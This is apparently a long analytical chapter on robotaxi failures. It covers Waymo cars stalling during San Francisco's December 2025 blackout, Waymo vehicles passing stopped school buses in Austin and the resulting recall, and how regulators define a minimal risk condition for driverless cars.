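Two years after Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, Waymo's robotaxis failed in the opposite way in the same city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had more than 2,500 driverless vehicles in several American cities by the end of 2025. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software could recognise a dark traffic light and had a rule for it. But in some cases the cars also waited for a remote worker to confirm that they could go, and too many were waiting at once that evening.

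### From the substation fire to the mayor's messages

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. If the situation is uncertain, the car requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits in place for an answer. Waymo (2026) described this procedure and gave its account of the day's events in a filing to the CPUC. San Francisco's transport agency replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The times below come from these two filings and from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a *San Francisco Chronicle* report on text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

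| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the *Chronicle* that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume |
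| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a disabled Waymo car blocks on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city dispatches firefighters to a fire in Chinatown, and a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports to the city about stuck robotaxis reach their peak |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all locations are clear |

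Waymo and the city give different accounts of when the trouble began. According to Waymo, its cars had no notable difficulty at dark signals in the first hours of the outage. The first incident in the city's records is the car at the substation, and city dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline for first responders from about 3 p.m. Both accounts may be accurate, since a single car can obstruct a fire engine even when Waymo has enough remote staff. If they are, the overload of remote staff explains only part of what went wrong.

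It is also unclear who caused the pause. The Voice of San Francisco reported on the Board of Supervisors' 2 March 2026 hearing on the blackout, where Waymo's explanation was that the electricity company, PG&E, had been too optimistic about when the power would return. Lurie told reporters that he had phoned Mawakana and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately". His first text came only nine minutes before the pause, and at 8:24 p.m. he was still asking whether the cars were off the roads, so nobody seems to have told him clearly that the service had stopped.

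Some of Waymo's cars remained on the streets after the pause began. Waymo let riders finish trips already in progress, and the other cars had to find somewhere to park or drive to a depot through junctions without working traffic lights. That may be why reports to the city peaked after the pause. Fortune reported that the service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Waymo could decide when to resume because neither state regulator had suspended its permits. Cruise lost that choice in 2023 when its permits were suspended.

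### Counting the stops

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. According to the later filing, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area for at least part of the period between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC defines such an event as a stop of two minutes or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

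Some accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled, but only 829 entered the area, and Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, put Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800. Cars in the area stopped nearly twice on average, though some may not have stopped at all and others may have stopped many times.

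The count also includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam or a stationary vehicle ahead, and Waymo says nobody can be sure whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. The count leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes. Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate, because some stops happened away from dark signals and a car that waited ten minutes before crossing may appear in both numbers.

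More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest by hand, and the percentage implies that there were at most 63 of these. The SFCTA gives "at least 63" and the SFMTA allowed for as many as 64, so the true figure is probably 63. It includes some cars that had parked out of the way. The 96 per cent is only partly reassuring, because a three-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. Without the durations, nobody can calculate the total loss of performance as in the hospital example.

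### A check that suits one car

When a single robotaxi meets a broken traffic light, asking for confirmation takes perhaps half a minute and a wrong decision could kill somebody, so the check is clearly worthwhile. Waymo introduced it early on as a precaution and says it worked in smaller outages. But it relies on few cars needing help at the same time, and a large blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to ask. Schweitzer described this weakness of uniform networks.

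An invented example shows how the waits grow. A company has 300 cars in the district that loses power, and 10 remote staff. Each request takes one person a minute, so the staff can answer 10 a minute. On an ordinary evening each car sends one request for help an hour, which makes 5 requests a minute, and staff answer them straight away. In the blackout, each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. That makes 15 requests a minute, so at first the backlog grows by 5 cars a minute.

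The growth slows down, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. If B is the number of cars standing still, then once all the staff are busy B changes each minute by

(300 − B)/20 − 10.

The fraction is the number of new requests per minute from the cars still moving, and the 10 is the number of answers per minute. About 65 cars are stopped after 20 minutes and about 95 after an hour. The backlog levels off at 100, when the 200 cars still moving make requests as fast as the staff can answer them. A third of the fleet is then stopped in the road, and each stopped car waits 10 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give.

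Stopped cars also block other traffic. Suppose the resulting jams make each request harder to judge, so that it takes a minute and a half. The staff can then answer only 6.7 requests a minute, the backlog settles at 167 cars, and the wait rises to 25 minutes. Increasing the time per request by half has made the wait two and a half times as long. Real jams could be worse, because a robotaxi stuck behind another may send its own request, and a blocked car can't move even after it gets permission.

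The next table gives the settled values for these cases and for two possible remedies. It ignores random bunching of requests.

| Invented case | A moving car asks every | Staff | Minutes per request | Cars standing | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 60 minutes | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 minute |
| Blackout | 20 minutes | 10 | 1 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| Blackout with jams | 20 minutes | 10 | 1.5 | 167 | 25 minutes |
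| Blackout, half the requests | 40 minutes | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 minute |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 20 minutes | 20 | 1 | 14 | 1 minute |

Cars hardly wait until requests exceed what the staff can answer, and then the wait grows quickly. A company can therefore run close to its limit for months without noticing, as Holling's systems could sit near the edge of their domain. Waymo says its fleet coped for hours and then fell behind at about 5 p.m. This fits the pattern, although the company gives a simpler explanation, the scale and persistence of the outage.

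The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If ten robotaxis are waiting in a line and staff answer the front car last, the nine behind it stay stuck until then, even though their own requests have been answered. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that pictures from that Saturday showed some Waymo cars blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which he thought would be difficult for a company that treats each vehicle as independent. Before Waymo gave its explanation, he considered three causes: a loss of wireless communications, cars that rejected the advice they received, and poor management of requests when there were too many to answer. The backlog that Waymo later described makes the third the most plausible, but a shortage of staff could also have caused that backlog.

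The number of staff available for San Francisco that evening is not public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car remotely.

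Tesla's ride service had no such bottleneck, because its cars in California still had a person in the driver's seat and did not have to queue for human help. A Tesla representative told a CPUC conference in January that its rides had continued uninterrupted (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026).

### Work for dispatchers and firefighters

The outage would have strained the emergency services even without robotaxis. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls, compared with an average of 2,785. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with the usual 507, and sent crews to free people from lifts and check building alarms. The SFMTA acknowledges that the large majority of the 911 calls were unrelated to autonomous vehicles.

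Dispatchers placed 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, about a third of the total. Waymo told the supervisors in March that the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge therefore left cars stuck and overloaded the line that was supposed to help emergency crews deal with them.

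The city identified 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, immobilised Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, one of which lost 41 minutes. The fire department's records contain three cases in which a Waymo car hindered its work:

- **The substation.** Firefighters had to move a car out of the road before other units could get through to the fire that had caused the blackout.
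- **The ambulance.** It was on its way to a call in the South of Market district. Staff first rang Waymo at 5:28 p.m. and rang again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The city's filing gives no outcome for the patient.
- **The Chinatown fire.** The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a robotaxi blocked a later one. The city had sent the robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. At 5:53, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about the car.

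A firefighter who needs to move a robotaxi first tries to direct it with hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls so the firefighter can drive it away. At the March hearing, Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency management department, said her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars and that this was not tenable. Waymo's representatives agreed that the reliance on first responders was too great.

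These records almost certainly miss some of the work. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents and considers that an undercount, because its staff put their duties ahead of paperwork. The hospital porters' efforts were similarly missing from the delivery figures. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco effectively subsidise the development and operation of automated vehicles. However, the city admits that it cannot easily separate delays caused by robotaxis from those caused by the blackout itself.

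Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge" for its fleet. That is reasonable for the number of dark signals, but it does not excuse the failure of Waymo's hotline, which had also failed in an earlier emergency. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from Mayor Lurie. During the blackout six months later, the city again had to rely on his personal contact with a Waymo executive, Mawakana. Lurie reached her almost immediately, according to Carroll, but texting her addresses was a poor substitute for a working hotline.

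### Fewer questions or more staff

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing assistance at once, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The queue example supports his view, since a car that parks early does not add to the backlog. Stopping early does make it harder for people to get home when public transport has also failed. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new riders while it completed the trips under way, and its wait of nearly an hour after the surge in requests looks too long.

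By contrast, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the traffic jams could have been resolved if the cars had been able to proceed without the extra confirmation. Waymo's main remedy partly addresses this by letting the company mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there have more information and send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner.

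In the invented example, halving the requests is enough to end the overload. But it also removes a human check at crowded junctions without working lights, where mistakes are more likely than usual. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the remote staff told a car not to go. If they almost never did, the check mainly caused delay and Riggs is right. If they often did, Waymo needs evidence that its updated software would make those decisions correctly.

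Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, would rather add human backup. She told Reuters, in an analysis carried by Cyprus Mail, that remote operations exist so that people are there when the system does not respond as it should, and that companies need backup staff for catastrophic failures. Doubling the staff also ends the overload in the example, but it would leave half of them with little to do on a normal day. A board member of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could keep enough operators for emergencies, which are by definition unexpected.

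Extra staff would not help if the wireless networks failed. Koopman and Cummings want regulators to demand more of large fleets, and Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which could block roads and cut communications as well as power. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications, so experts had foreseen much of what happened on 20 December. The cars also need a safe way to get out of the road when remote assistants don't respond. Smith has long wanted the definition of the minimal risk condition to rule out stopping just anywhere.

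Waymo accepted more blame for its dealings with the city than for its cars. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told the supervisors the company took full responsibility for the gaps in communication. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, he said Waymo now always kept a line of communication open for large events. The company also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

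### What Waymo declined to disclose

At the CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer refused to state publicly how many stops there had been. He argued that the number, combined with a map of the dark signals, could reveal how the company used its fleet, which was a trade secret. The judge asked whether even a bare total, such as 75 vehicles, was confidential, and the lawyer said yes. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the total, while reserving its right to keep similar data secret. Since the company could release the number so soon, it is hard to see what harm disclosing it at the conference would have done.

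Other gaps remained after the March hearing, where Waymo's representatives declined to tell the supervisors:

- how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic
- the ratio of remote operators to the cars in operation
- when the company would increase its capacity so that it could respond faster.

It is odd that Waymo refused to give the ratio, because it had published its worldwide staff and fleet figures two weeks earlier. But a worldwide average does not show how many people could have helped San Francisco that night. The city also lacks data on where each stop happened and how long it lasted, which Waymo reports to the CPUC in confidence. With that data, planners could find out whether the cars tend to get stuck near fire stations or on tram lines, for example, and rehearse for it.

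Smith asked Waymo to explain what had happened and why, what it did not yet know, and when it had put its remedies in place. The January filing partly meets this request by naming the cause and distinguishing measures already in force from plans. But most of the information an outsider would need to check the explanation is still missing.

### Fireworks and floods

The next large test in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026 and did not involve dark signals. Traffic came to a standstill in the Presidio, a park at the foot of the Golden Gate Bridge, as crowds left the fireworks at the bridge. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported dozens of stranded Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo acknowledged only "several" affected vehicles. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*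 (Trock, 2026) reported that Waymo's staff and the local authorities, including the fire department, took several hours to clear the cars.

One jam closely resembled Smith's description of robotaxis blocking robotaxis. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of Waymo cars at Lake and Arguello streets waited behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. Human drivers gradually realised that the line was not going to move and overtook the cars one at a time. The December updates could not have prevented this, because they addressed only stops at dark signals. A stopped car could still hold up the rest of the fleet. The flat batteries added another difficulty, since remote staff cannot guide a car with no power out of the road.

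Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. It told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*) that it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre. If so, communication had improved since December, even though the cars still got stuck. Heavy traffic after a public fireworks display is predictable, though the closures may well have been unplanned. A company could prepare for that traffic by charging its cars beforehand or keeping some of them away.

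Waymo's cars have also had trouble with flooding. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. It tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its software, but a car then drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). The Chinese company Baidu has also had robotaxis stop in large numbers. At least a hundred halted in traffic in one city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

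The floods reached San Francisco on 18 November, the wettest 18 November in the city centre since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that this time Waymo had followed the forecast for hours, put fewer cars on the road and contacted the local emergency agencies. It still did not suspend the service until about 11 a.m., and the mayor counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets. One stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside. After half an hour of failed attempts, staff moved it remotely into the right-hand lane.

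Five cars were stranded, far fewer than the 63 that people had to retrieve in December. This comparison makes Waymo look somewhat better than it should, because a mayor's count during a storm is less complete than a company's logs, and the two emergencies were different. But reducing the fleet in advance very probably helped, because it left fewer cars on the streets that could block traffic.

Five days later, with more storms and very high tides on the way, Waymo acted even earlier. It paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026, after several days of talks with the mayor, who publicly thanked the company. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), Waymo explained that it wanted to keep roads clear for first responders. The two sides were now agreeing beforehand to keep the cars off the roads, whereas in December 2025 the mayor had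 been texting an executive about cars that were already blocking the way.

This is a real change in how the organisation behaves, but it does little to show that the cars themselves can cope better. Riders also lose the service when travel is hardest, which would matter more if a city came to depend on robotaxis. And it works only when there is a forecast, whereas a substation fire gives no warning. After an earthquake, Waymo might have hundreds of cars on the streets, damaged roads between them and the depot, and no reliable connection to the people meant to help them.

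## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The law required the cars to stop, whereas in the San Francisco blackout they had stood still when they should have moved. The cars in Austin had not broken down and the service never paused, so a curve of lost performance would show no loss. The failure was a breach of a norm, and a year after Waymo installed its fix, the federal regulator NHTSA was still trying to establish whether the fix had worked.

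### The duty to stay stopped

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News. The arm is a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In Texas, drivers must then wait until the bus moves, the bus driver waves them on, or the signals turn off. On an undivided road, this applies in both directions. Drivers may not go as soon as the way looks clear, as they may at an ordinary stop sign, because the bus can hide a child who is about to step into the road.

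This is difficult for software. The signals change as the car approaches, so a car that may lawfully pass the bus at one moment may have to stop a few seconds later. The bus blocks the sensors' view of the children most at risk. The car must also wait even if its sensors detect an empty road, which is normally a good reason to drive on. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, adds that systems built on machine learning may struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign that means one thing on a post and another on a bus. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, an Austin school transport official similarly observed that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign.

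The incident that alerted the authorities happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

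### A feature for keeping out of the way

Waymo programs its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this caused no problems around school buses until the company changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Cruise's car had also moved to get out of the way of traffic, with much worse results.

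Austin's bus drivers had not reported a problem. The school district, Austin ISD, checked its video only after the news from Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. All 519 of the district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, Koopman points out, reports depend on somebody happening to see a violation.

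The table compares Waymo's changes with Austin ISD's running count. The main sources for 2025 are Waymo's recall report and the district's letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

| Date | Event | Austin's count since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software is on most of the fleet | Not yet known |
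| October | NHTSA opens its inquiry; Waymo finds the cause | 12 |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing a fix and reassures the district | 14 |
| 17 November | Every affected car has the fix | 19 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | At least 20 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker's mistake | 24 |
| 25 March | A car passes another bus | At least 25 |
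| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of the fix | No new total |

The district complained that five violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November. These violations show that the company reassured the district too early, but they are weak evidence against the fix, since Waymo was still installing it and the cars involved may not have had it yet. The violations after 17 November are harder to explain.

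Waymo linked 12 citations up to 14 November to the defect, while the district had recorded 19 violations by the time of its letter. Waymo may have left out some of the other seven because it had not confirmed their cause, but some may have had a different cause, which the fix would not have removed.

### The district asks for a pause

On 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it would file a recall. In WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025), the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said Waymo had disagreed with the district's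 risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating". Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides at the start and end of the school day, according to Education Week (2026).

The district could send Waymo a $300 ticket for each violation, but it evidently could not make the company stop. In early December it tried to help instead, lending Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for four hours of tests with two of the company's cars. Two or three more violations followed the tests.

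Waymo later accepted similar restrictions elsewhere. Besides the weather limits that came with its flood recall, it restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's letter on the resulting recall. The Austin request was broader, covering more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. Koopman suggests narrower options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route cars away from buses, either of which would have left the city with some service.

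### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The best-documented violation happened on 12 January, after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles in all passed the bus.

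The software had stopped the car correctly, but the remote worker gave a wrong answer that undid its decision. During the blackout, the problem had been slow answers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear whether the worker had a poor view, misread the scene or answered in a hurry. One possible safeguard is to keep the car stopped while its own sensors detect active signals, whatever the remote worker answers. Cars would then occasionally get stuck behind buses with faulty lights.

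### What a software recall proves

Under US law, a vehicle recall usually begins when the manufacturer finds that its vehicles have a safety defect or break a federal safety standard. The manufacturer must tell NHTSA what the defect is, how many vehicles may have it, how it was discovered and what the remedy will be. It must also notify the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge.

Little of this applied to Waymo in the usual way, because it owned every affected car and had updated them all by 17 November. When it filed the recall on 10 December, there were no owners to notify and no cars left to repair. The recall put the defect on the public record but did not change how the cars drove. Koopman counts two failed fixes by early 2026, and the district also described the November update and the December recall as separate attempts. Waymo's report describes only one fix, so Koopman and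 the district may have counted it twice.

Filing a recall does not prove that the remedy works, because NHTSA does not test a software update before the manufacturer installs it. In its report, Waymo mentions "successful validation" but gives no results. The remedy was aimed mainly at one cause, the priority given to keeping out of the way, although the update included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. The remedy could have worked as described and still not prevented the violation of 12 January.

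NHTSA has strong powers to ask questions. In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, what part remote assistance played, and what tests Waymo had run. A company that fails to answer risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed that inquiry and opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to formally review whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

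The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Austin's violations alone do not explain why most incidents came after the fix, since 19 of the 24 known by mid-January came before it was complete. NHTSA probably counted incidents in other cities or ones that the cameras missed. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate fell, because that period lasted almost a year, compared with about three months of school before it.

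### Average safety and a specific duty

When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Waymo also reported that none of the school-bus violations linked to the defect had led to a collision. In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. A reader of Koopman's newsletter concluded that if robotaxis save many lives overall, poor behaviour in a few rare situations may be acceptable.

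Waymo's cars seem to have passed stopped school buses illegally more often, for their number, than human drivers, who do so often themselves. Koopman's rough estimate is that they broke this law perhaps ten times as often. A simple check supports the direction, if not the exact figure. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by people, or some 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars committed 24 violations in about that time, which is roughly one in 150. To match the average, they would have had to make up about the same share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. This is unlikely, as Waymo had only 577 cars registered in the whole of Texas the following May, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

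The absence of collisions is also weak evidence about the risk. By a rule of thumb, n trials without an event rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which for 24 passes is one in eight. The real risk is surely far lower, since human drivers pass thousands of stopped school buses each year and seldom hit a child, but 24 passes without a collision are too few to show that.

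Relying on the overall record poses another problem. Waymo says the behaviour first appeared with a new software version. If so, many of the miles behind its safety figures were driven by earlier software without the defect, and they could not be used to predict what the new version would do at a school bus. Koopman raised this problem before the NTSB had published anything.

The crash record is a good reason not to ban the cars, but the district was asking only for a temporary pause at certain hours. Waymo's best reply would be that passengers would have switched to human drivers, who by its figures injure more pedestrians. That added risk might outweigh the risk at the buses. Waymo began to compare the risks on 30 October, but its recall report does not give the result. Without that result, the district had little reason to accept the company's judgement over its own. The law also lets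 children and parents rely on traffic stopping, and a good average safety record elsewhere in the city does not protect a child crossing in front of a bus.

### Evidence that the cars comply

In November 2026, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Austin had about 20 weeks of school in that time, and at the previous autumn's rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about 30. If Waymo's account is complete, luck could hardly explain the absence of citations. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and Waymo may have changed how often its cars drive near buses.

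A better measure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars pass illegally, which is presumably why NHTSA asked for the number of encounters. By the same rule of thumb, showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. Waymo would also need to explain each violation since the fix, to distinguish remote workers' errors from software defects. Staged tests can help with rare cases, such as a child hidden in front of the bus, but the December session in the car park shows that they are not enough.

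Waymo would also have to renew the proof when its software changes. A change to the prediction software made a previously harmless feature cause these violations, and a later update could cause a similar problem. Waymo could repeat the school-bus tests before each release and then check the results on the road. Austin's cameras would be a good independent source for that check, provided someone also counts how often Waymo's cars stopped and waited for a bus.

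## What the law asks of a driverless vehicle that cannot carry on

The rules for a driverless car that cannot finish its trip are much vaguer than the Texas rules on school buses, which set out when drivers must stop and how long they must wait. The rules for driverless cars mattered a great deal in San Francisco, where Cruise's car drove off to find a better place to stop and Waymo's cars stood in streets that fire engines needed. The United Nations, Great Britain and California have all written rules that bear on this situation. Engineers call the stop itself the minimal risk condition.

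### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers, publishes the usual vocabulary of driving automation. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) defines the minimal risk condition in one sentence, which is easier to follow phrase by phrase:

- "A stable, stopped condition": a car that crawls along with its hazard lights on has not reached it.
- "to which a user or an ADS may bring a vehicle": the ADS, or automated driving system, is the hardware and software that do the driving.
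- "after performing the DDT fallback": DDT stands for dynamic driving task, which means steering, braking and watching the road. The fallback is the response to a failure, or to leaving the conditions for which the system was designed.
- "in order to reduce the risk of a crash": the definition mentions no other risk.
- "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued."

A note to the definition of minimal risk condition allows the car to stop "within its current travel path", leave the lane or return to a depot. A robotaxi blocking the exit of a fire station can therefore meet the definition if it is unlikely to hit anything or be hit, even if it delays a fire engine. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) likewise recognises stopping in the traffic lane and stopping on the shoulder as the two basic manoeuvres for reaching the condition.

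SAE also uses the term to distinguish level 3 automation from level 4. A level 3 car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over and, if necessary, bring it to a minimal risk condition, whereas a level 4 car must be able to reach that condition without help. J3016 is a recommended practice, not a law, but a company that calls its cars level 4 is claiming that they can do this when something goes wrong.

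### Smith's floor

Smith thinks this claim means little if any stop counts. In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he proposed splitting the minimal risk condition in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state this particular driving system can reach, given any faults in the system, the vehicle and the road. The *expected* condition is the state a working driving system should reach in the same vehicle on the same road. If the car cannot reach the expected condition, its driving system has failed.

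He gives three examples:

| What happens | Attainable condition | Expected condition | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer knocks out critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

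Smith concludes from this distinction that, at a minimum, a vehicle that cannot continue must stop outside any active lane, unless the road or some part of the vehicle other than its driving system makes that impossible. Without this requirement, he argues, the definition of level 4 is circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, every system that stops has reached it, and a system that can only stop in its lane counts as level 4. Level 3 then disappears as a separate category, because its standard example, a car that stops when its driver fails to take over but does not reliably reach the shoulder, would also be level 4.

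The argument about circularity is convincing, but the floor is hard to apply. Smith concedes that the driving system can be hard to distinguish from the rest of the vehicle, for example when both use the same brake actuator. A lost data connection raises a similar problem, since a broken modem might count as part of the driving system, whereas a phone network outage belongs to the environment. The classification hardly matters for a lost connection, because a car with working sensors and steering can reach the kerb without one.

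The floor could also lead a company to make a damaged car move, as Cruise's did, when it should stay still. Smith guards against this by separating the two conditions. The car should take the safest option it has, and the floor only determines whether the result counts as a failure.

A more serious gap is that the minimum standard covers only active lanes. A robotaxi that pulls off the road onto a fire station's forecourt meets this standard but still blocks the fire engines. Smith also proposes ranking stopping places, from a live lane to a car park, which could address this problem if the ranking also took account of who needs the space.

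After the blackout, Smith applied his distinction to Waymo. He thought level 3 was arguably the better label if its cars simply paused in an active lane to wait for remote assistance, as a human driver would not. That label would be awkward because the cars have nobody in the driver's seat.

### From minimal to mitigated

Smith also mentioned, with regret, that the term might soon become "mitigated risk condition". The UN rules appear to have adopted the new name, but J3016 has not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records a late amendment that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the finished rules by the security company AUTOCRYPT, also uses the new term. The April 2021 edition of J3016 still seems to be the latest, although its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's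 *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is awaiting revision.

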